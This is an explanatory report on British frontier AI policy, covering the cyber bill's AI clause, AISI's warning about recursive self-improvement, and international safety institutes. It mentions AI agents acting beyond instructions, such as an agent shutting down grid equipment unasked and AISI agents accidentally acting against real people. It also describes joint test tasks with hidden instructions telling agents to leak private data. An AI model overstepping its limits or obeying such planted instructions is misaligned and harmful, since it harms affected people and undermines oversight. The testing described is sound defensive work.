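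Most of the bill's duties fall on organisations that run or support essential services. It would extend the rules to large data centres, companies that manage big flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized providers of outsourced IT, a minister told the Lords in a July speech published on Westminster Brief. Companies that only train AI models are not among the organisations listed. Those covered would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

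The AI clause might apply to developers, but commentators disagree about how much power it would give ministers over them. Smith thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them run tests, and punish those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

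Smith and Miller each have a reason to stress one side. Smith worries that regulation could drive models away from Britain, and Miller's company monitors AI agents, so stricter rules could bring it customers. Both could be right if the clause gives ministers broad powers that they can use only after a certain kind of incident. Ministers will set the details in secondary legislation (regulations made under an act) after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

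If an electricity company gave an AI agent access to its network and the agent shut down equipment without being asked, the company would probably have to report it. Ministers could use the new clause to investigate, perhaps by questioning the model's developer. According to Miller, reporting would be voluntary if staff stopped the agent in time. Neither Miller nor Smith describes any duty for the developer to tell the government if it had seen the same behaviour in its own laboratory a month before launch.

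The bill would therefore certainly bind operators and their IT suppliers, but it would bind developers only in circumstances that ministers have yet to define. On Smith's reading, ministers might be able to demand tests of a supplier's model before release. That power would still be much narrower than a general right for AISI to see frontier models, which is roughly what Clark's questioner had asked about.

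### The letter of 29 November

AISI's strongest public warning came while the bill was unfinished. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon.

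The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, and AISI wrote that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It warned that AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, which could lead to serious harm, but described itself as highly uncertain. In the published quotations, AISI does not ask for a law.

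Burnham responded with four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

- People can notice when an AI system is not doing what they want, and can step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
- Outside experts can verify how well developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

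Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact". Before the group's next meeting in Miami, AISI is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

None of this binds developers. The guardrails are principles, and G20 agreements are normally political promises that no court can enforce. The committee can settle disputes between ministers, but it needs an act of Parliament to impose duties on companies. Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent.

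He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. According to ITPro, AISI found that by February 2026 the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling in less than five months, down from eight. If it doubled every five months, it would grow about fivefold in the year before the summit. The government has offered very little that would bind developers during that year, apart from any requirements the cyber bill may impose.

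It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident that made the letter urgent. A few days before the letter, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham thought AI tools had probably assisted the attack. The bill covers essential services, and the further amendment Downing Street promised would only commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should follow the new rules.

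### Why there is still no law on frontier AI

Three explanations for the lack of legislation are plausible. Ministers may have lacked the evidence to write a good law. Domestic politics and relations with the United States may have prevented one. Or AISI's existence may have made a law seem less urgent. The table compares these explanations with what happened.

| Event | Evidence was not ready | Politics and US relations | AISI made a law seem less urgent |
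|---|---|---|---|
| White paper proposes no immediate law, March 2023 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit, because AISI did not exist |
| Labour promises binding rules, 2024 | Fits poorly | Fits, since parties make promises in elections | Fits poorly |
| Clark repeats the promise, July 2025 | Fits poorly | Mixed, since Trump had been in office for six months | Fits poorly |
| Minister resists AI amendments to the cyber bill, February 2026 | Fits poorly, since he did not ask for more evidence | Fits | Fits, since he cited AISI |
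| Still no AI bill, May 2026 | Fits poorly, after AISI's Trends Report | Fits | Fits |
| Government tables its own AI clause, October 2026 | Mixed, since the new evidence came mostly from accidents | Mixed, since the pressure was public but the clause could affect American companies | Fits poorly, since AISI had just regained access |

Ministers' promises of legislation became vaguer as AISI learned more, which suggests that missing evidence was not the main cause of the delay. In 2025 Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks", which was a fair reason for caution. But that December the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that Britain now had a "clear, evidence-based view" of what the most advanced systems could do.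 Their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks, for example, had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. The following May the government still had no AI bill and had not said what further evidence it was waiting for.

The announcement also said that AISI's report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Many scientists would think that proper, but it meant that somebody else in government had to turn the findings into proposals, and there is little public sign that anyone has. Missing evidence helps explain why ministers have not given themselves the power to block releases, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they have not required developers to give AISI access.

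A political explanation fits the dates better. Press reports linked the delay to Trump in early 2025, and rules for British infrastructure were put into a bill while rules for American developers were not. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. He pledged to take personal charge of the issue only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter. But the explanation fits partly because "politics" can account for almost any delay or change of mind.

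The narrower claim, that ministers were afraid of upsetting Washington, is easier to test. On 19 October they tabled a clause that could affect American companies, which seems to count against the claim. But they had announced a week earlier that AISI's early testing would continue, so they may have waited until access looked safe. The September dispute is better evidence, because when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models, the government negotiated for weeks and did not propose a legal right of access.

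In May The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules with some similarities to AISI's approach, so American opposition to testing itself may not be the obstacle. The administration might object more to Britain introducing a test before the United States does.

Ministers could also fear that developers would delay products in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures are only limited evidence for that fear. Britain has no frontier AI law, so no such law caused the British delays. All else being equal, the EU's AI Act could explain at most the four-point difference between the UK and the EU, and other European rules may account for some of that. But the percentages don't show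 which models were late or by how long, and a short delay to the best cyber-defence model could matter more than a long delay to ten minor ones.

The case that AISI made a law seem less urgent rests mostly on how ministers answer questions. When an MP told Narayan in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were insufficient, Narayan pointed to AISI and to existing rules on the use of AI. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then said that AISI's analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that the law had made a number of those cases illegal and that the government would enforce it. In September, after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that Britain would keep testing models and base its policy on evidence, according to LBC.

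Citing AISI is the best answer a minister can give when asked why AI legislation has been delayed, whatever the real reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers would cite it in 95% of their answers if they thought it made a law less urgent, and in 80% if they were delaying for political reasons. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would hear a minister cite AISI and raise the probability of the first only from 50% to about 54%.

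AISI also can't have caused the original reluctance to legislate, which came before it. Most likely, ministers chose when to act for political reasons, and AISI made waiting easier to defend. Another loss of access could help test this. If ministers had been relying on AISI as a substitute for a law, losing access should push them towards a legal duty, whereas if they mainly feared Washington, they would probably negotiate again.

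### Where AISI's findings changed a proposal

If an AISI finding shaped a proposal, the proposal should address that finding, and there should be some sign that the proposal would have been different without it. A minister mentioning AISI is not enough to show this influence.

The clearest case is Burnham's call for an international agreement. Downing Street said his view of self-improving AI came from conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI companies. AISI had warned that people might lose the ability to oversee AI, and the first guardrail requires that they be able to step in. AISI therefore seems to have influenced how Burnham described the danger, and probably what he put first.

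The other guardrails have several possible sources. In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. Many groups had already asked for incident reporting and independent checks, and Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before the date on AISI's letter. Burnham might well have made a similar proposal without the letter, especially after the cyberattack, though perhaps with less emphasis on self-improvement.

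The AI clause in the cyber bill has a weaker connection to AISI's expertise. AISI published evidence about AI and hacking throughout the bill's passage, but in February the government still argued against naming AI in it. Miller writes that the attack on Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents. AISI's own agents had accidentally acted against real people the same month, and that accident may have helped to change ministers' minds. There is no public evidence that any of AISI's test results did so.

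AISI has probably had more influence on spending than on legislation. Downing Street said the Budget provided another £500m for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Some of it will pay for AISI's work, and ministers can spend it without deciding what developers must do.

The standards AISI is due to publish before the Miami meeting could be a better test. If they specify how long testers need with a model, or what evidence a developer should provide before release, Parliament could copy those requirements into a bill, and anyone could compare the two texts.

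## Whether other countries can copy the model

Any government will be able to read the testing standards that AISI is due to publish, but it will need testers to apply them. Burnham offered help at the end of November 2026, when he said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. Several governments already have institutes that resemble AISI. They have copied some parts quite easily, but only the United States is known to have matched AISI's early access to models.

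### The pattern in 2024

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Testing models was their central activity, but they also did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with industry and other governments. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

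Other governments were already departing from this pattern. The European Union's AI Office tested models but also regulated the market. Singapore gave the work to an existing research centre, and France wanted its centre to promote innovation as well as safety. Araujo and colleagues thought that a later wave of institutes might suit developing countries better if it paid more attention to the benefits of AI. In India, for example, people mainly discussed AI's effects on health, education and agriculture.

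Funding for the first three institutes has since diverged. In 2024 the study put AISI's funding at £100m until 2030, but AISI now reports £66m a year. The American institute's regular budget has stayed at $10m. A government that wants to copy "the AISI model" therefore has to choose between the small technical office that several countries had in 2024 and the much larger body that only Britain has built.

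### Which parts are scarce

A technical team inside government is the easiest part to copy. Britain did not need an Act of Parliament to create one, and as far as is known, neither did most of the countries that followed it. Getting ministers to listen to the team is harder. AISI had a prime minister's backing from the start, and one of its leaders, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister.

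Britain also relaxed its usual limits on pay. Other governments can do the same, but they will be competing for the same few people. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff use about their own jobs. AISI probably benefits from being in London, where Google DeepMind is based, because DeepMind's researchers can join it without moving. A government in Nairobi or Canberra would have to persuade more candidates to move, or train its own.

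Money is less of an obstacle for rich countries. AISI's £66m is roughly £1 in every £20,000 that the British government spends. Few poorer countries could justify spending that much on a single testing body, particularly if they expected other governments to do the testing anyway.

Computing is much easier to get in some countries than in others. A small institute can test closed models with ordinary office computers and a budget for access fees, because the models run on the developer's machines. It needs much more computing to run large open-weight models itself. AISI can use Britain's public supercomputers for this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

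AISI's ties to the security agencies depend on GCHQ's technical expertise and its close relationship with American intelligence, both of which Britain built long before AI. Most countries have intelligence agencies, but few have either of these advantages. A country without such ties can still test for fraud, unreliable answers or leaks of personal data, because these tests require little classified knowledge.

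Early access to AI models is the hardest part to copy, because a government cannot secure it by spending money. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that only Britain and the United States had it from all three leading developers. Another country would have to offer those companies something that AISI and the American centre do not already provide.

Grants and tools are much easier to share. AISI gives its software away, and a country can join a British funding scheme instead of designing one. Canada's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project at its launch in July 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Canadian institute could support research without finding its own reviewers for every proposal.

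### Eight institutes compared

"Not established" means that the table's sources do not give the answer, though it may well be public. "None known" relies partly on Narayan's statement to MPs and does not rule out a confidential arrangement.

| Country | Start | Budget | Staff | Own testing | Access to unreleased models | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | $10m a year, or about $15m in 2026 with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No act of its own; a bill is before Congress |
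| Japan | February 2024 | Not established | Not established | Took part in joint tests | None known | Government body with no regulatory powers in 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024, in an existing centre | $37m to set up that centre in 2022; current figure not established | Not established | Ran the main tests in part of a joint exercise | None known | Not established |
| South Korea | After October 2024 | Not established | Not established | Ran variations in a joint exercise | None known | Not established |
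| Canada | Funding announced April 2024 | C$50m; period not established | Not established | Took part in joint tests | None known | Not established |
| France | By October 2024 | Not established | Not established | Ran variations in a joint exercise | None known | Not established |
| India | After October 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established | None known | Not established |
| Australia | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Has in-house specialists and took part in joint tests | None known, despite agreements with developers | Part of a government department |

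### The American centre

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all American, which gives CAISI an advantage that no other institute can copy. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI also reported that developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. As described, this access is at least as good as AISI's.

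CAISI has far less money than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15m, made up of its usual $10m and a $10m government loan spread over two years. On that basis, AISI has nearly six times as much.

A shortage of money doesn't explain most of what happened to CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May CAISI had to take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards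 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

CAISI's expertise gave it little influence over the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but that presidential advisers and business leaders had much more effect on the decision. No company or federal agency is legally required to follow CAISI's advice. AISI's advice is not binding either, so a British government that lost interest in the institute could sideline it in much the same way.

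Transformer also noted that the safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that AISI tests better, because developers choose what to include in those reports and CAISI may have sent its findings to officials under secrecy rules. CAISI had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before.

The ban on publishing may have had gaps. In late July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading American models at hacking. Officials had little reason to suppress that result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry skills developed through a partnership with the centre. Both publications came through partners, which could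 be a useful route for an institute whose government wants it to keep quiet.

Congress could make CAISI harder to close by establishing it in law, though a president could still appoint a weak director or ignore its findings. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would do this and provide $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100m, slightly more than AISI's budget, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre.

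The American case shows that early access and good staff do not guarantee a useful institute. If ministers can silence it or replace its leaders within days, the public gains very little from its tests. A government copying AISI would be wise to decide who may publish the institute's findings before any of them cause embarrassment.

### Australia

Australia had no big developers and started more than two years after Britain. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and that year the government announced plans for an institute. Lundie, writing for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that it was due in early 2026. On 25 May Narayan was in Canberra to sign an agreement between AISI and the Australian institute. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the institute as still "being established".

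Under the agreement, the institutes will share information about new AI abilities and risks, do joint research on testing, and support the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that they may exchange staff. Staff exchanges may help a new institute more than shared documents, because much of the skill in testing is practical, such as telling whether the model or the test has failed. An Australian who spent six months on AISI's red team could take that skill home.

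Neither government's account mentions access to unreleased models. Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States did provide for sharing model access, according to AISI's blog. The difference makes sense because the United States could offer Britain a close relationship with the companies, whereas AISI holds the companies' models on terms that may not let it share them. Australia has its own memoranda with frontier developers, but its institute's description of them mentions only "collaborating on AI safety and security".

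Australia's AI Safety Institute differs from AISI in more than size. It says it has three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to harms, and to shape how people develop and use AI. It monitors how AI affects families, communities and businesses, which is closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted from AISI. It also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, and with CSIRO, the national science agency.

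This seems a sensible choice for a country without early access. Anyone can study what a released model does in Australian hospitals or schools, and AISI is unlikely to do it for them. But it leaves Australia relying on AISI, CAISI or the developers for warnings before release. The Australian institute is also too new for anyone to judge how well its advice reaches regulators.

### What £5m would buy

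AISI has £66m a year and a little over 100 technical staff, so it spends roughly £660,000 per technical employee, counting all its costs. At that rate, a smaller country with £5m a year could support about eight technical staff.

The figure is crude because most of the £0.66m is not pay. AISI's top salary for a technical specialist, £145,000, is less than a quarter of it. The rest covers costs such as managers, computing, security and outside research. A new institute that gave no grants could employ more people with the same money. CAISI's figures give a second estimate. If it has about 30 staff and $15m, it spends roughly £0.38m on each, and at that rate £5m would pay for 13.

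Some costs also do not shrink with the size of the team. Suppose an institute needs £2m a year for a secure office, basic systems and a director's staff, plus £0.5m for each tester. A budget of £5m would pay for six testers and £10m would pay for 16, so doubling the budget would nearly triple the team. This is a reason for neighbouring countries to share an institute. Free software also helps by lowering the fixed cost.

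Whether it has six or 13 members, the team could not cover hacking, biology, persuasion and safeguards as AISI does. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security for testers in this position. The advice is to work out first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and look further only if it finds something. A small institute might, for instance, assess whether its country's tax office should buy a certain chatbot, and leave tests involving nerve agents to AISI.

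### Joint testing

Institutes can also pool their staff. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

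The network dropped the word "safety" from its name and works mainly on methods. In July 2026 it published its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model and keep adequate records. It should make results from different countries easier to compare, but no member has to follow it. Members also have their own aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

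By November 2026 the network had published three joint tests. The first was on methods for testing general-purpose models. The second examined how safeguards held up in languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The third tested AI agents, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Neither of the last two reports lists the United States as a participant.

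In the third test, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on hacking. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on each risk. Some were direct requests to do something harmful, and others were innocent requests with a trap. An agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, or post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do real damage.

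The participants translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Singapore then ran two models as agents, two other models judged the results, and people who knew each language checked the judgments. If both agents attempted every task in all nine languages, people had 2,844 records to read. One country would struggle to find enough qualified readers, but a small team can manage the 316 records in each language. For this kind of work, a joint test is clearly better than ten separate ones.

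The exercise is much less useful as an early warning. The tasks came mostly from public collections, so developers could have trained on them. Seah and colleagues did not name the models and were more interested in improving the method than in the models' scores. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025 and the full report followed in January 2026, by which time developers had released newer models, whereas a test before release might have to be finished in a week.

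### Who controls a joint test

Adan and colleagues examined who did what in all three exercises. They distinguish control over the design, such as which harms to test and how to score the answers, from control over the resources, including the computing, the money and the access to models. An institute can have some control over the design without having any over the resources.

Kenya is their main example. In an earlier exercise its staff annotated results. In the third they wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them, translated and checked material in Kiswahili, and contributed to the analysis of hacking. The report credits them as authors. But the other 148 tasks on fraud and leaks came from existing collections. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya running any.

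Adan and colleagues do not claim that Kenya was unable to repeat the test on its own. Their evidence comes from published documents, which can miss unrecorded work. France and South Korea ran some variations of their own, so members outside the leading pair could have a larger role. The study still supports the fairly strong conclusion that taking part in a joint test does not by itself enable a country to test independently.

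The network could change this with few extra resources by letting a different member run the models each time, helped by the previous leader. A member's first attempt would probably be slower and contain more mistakes, but the member would then have a team that knew how to do the work.

### Using British software and British findings

A country can also use AISI's work without joining anything. With Inspect, a team of eight can start from existing tests and spend its time on questions that only local people can answer. AISI presented its Engineering Playbook to the network in Seoul in July. British tools are not the only choice, since Singapore used its own software, Moonshot, for the third joint test.

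An entry on the AI Security Institute in the OECD's policy database goes further, describing an AI Safety Evaluations Platform on which invited foreign partners can run standard tests. AISI's blog does not list such a platform, and the entry gives the wrong date for AISI's change of name, so relying on its description would be unwise.

A country can't use software to test a model it can't get, so it would need AISI's findings instead. Burnham's offer could mean that AISI would only explain its published results to foreign officials, or that it would share unpublished results before a launch or test a model for a particular danger at another government's request. Downing Street did not say which it meant, which countries qualified, or who would pay.

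Britain's closest allies are likely to get the most information. Under a partnership renewed in October 2026, Britain and Canada can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the text, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the two countries also promise regular exchanges on AI abilities and say they will explore coordinated tests. AISI issued a joint statement with Germany in June, but Germany, Japan, India and Kenya are outside the alliance and may have to wait for reports with the secrets removed.

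AISI also designs its tests around British concerns, so some of its results are less useful abroad. Any country can use a finding that a new model can break into a company network, but Kenya can learn little about how well a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili from a finding that they work in English. A small country would probably make the best use of the offer by relying on AISI's findings about hacking and weapons, and doing its own tests of models in its languages and public services.

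### Whether developers would serve twenty testers

If 20 governments each asked for early access, a developer would have to set up accounts for 20 teams, answer their questions and trust them all with an unreleased product. Nick Clegg of Meta complained about this in 2024, when the company had far fewer institutes to deal with.

The benefit of each extra tester falls quickly. In an invented example, each tester has a 30% chance of finding any particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking something important, and takes five days of the developer's staff time.

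| Number of testers | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Chance of at least one leak | Developer's staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 5 days |
| 2 | 51% | 2% | 10 days |
| 5 | 83% | 5% | 25 days |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 50 days |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18% | 100 days |

Adding a second tester raises the chance of finding the flaw by 21 percentage points, but going from ten testers to 20 raises it by less than three and requires another 50 days. Even that gain is an overestimate, because it assumes that the testers work differently. Twenty teams running the same tests from the same free collection would find mostly the same flaws. A tester with a rare skill is worth more than the table shows. For example, a team that can attack a model in Telugu might find a flaw that AISI and CAISI never would.

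A developer free to choose would therefore give access to a few testers and refuse the rest. It would accept its own government, which it can hardly refuse, and perhaps AISI. Other governments would do better to ask for places on a joint team than for separate access. A developer might agree to one test by eight people from five countries if it replaced five separate tests. Britain and Canada plan to develop compatible standards that would help each recognise the other's security practices. Similar standards for testing would make it easier for a government to accept results from tests it did not run.

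Access mostly stops being a problem once a product is released, because a government can pay for it like any other customer. Twenty institutes could then test the same product in 20 languages without asking the company for much.

### Whether sharing spreads the dependence

Countries that test jointly share the work, the cost and some of the knowledge, but countries that rely on AISI's findings are all exposed if AISI loses access to a model or makes a mistake. If 15 governments had been counting on AISI for early warnings in September 2026, they would all have lost information about Anthropic's newest model at the same time. They might not have known, because the refusal became public through a newspaper. If AISI missed a flaw, all 16 governments, including the UK's, would have false confidence in the model.

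A country can limit this by checking a sample of AISI's results on models it can buy. If it repeats one test in ten and gets similar results, it has some reason to trust the other nine. Its staff also learn how the tests work, so it would be ready to test more if AISI's help stopped. Adan and colleagues argue that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. Repeating a test gives a country some control over methods and publication, but not over whether the developer will keep the model available.

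The other nine members of the network all depend on the United States for early access to American models, and no arrangement among themselves would change that. Burnham's offer could even make Britain's position worse. American officials might accept a few dozen cleared British scientists studying an unreleased model but object to their findings reaching 20 foreign governments. Developers could object too, for fear of leaks. If either made secrecy a condition of access, AISI would have to choose between keeping its access and giving others the help it has promised. It could avoid some of that conflict by agreeing with each developer in advance what it may share and when, and by telling other governments the limits.
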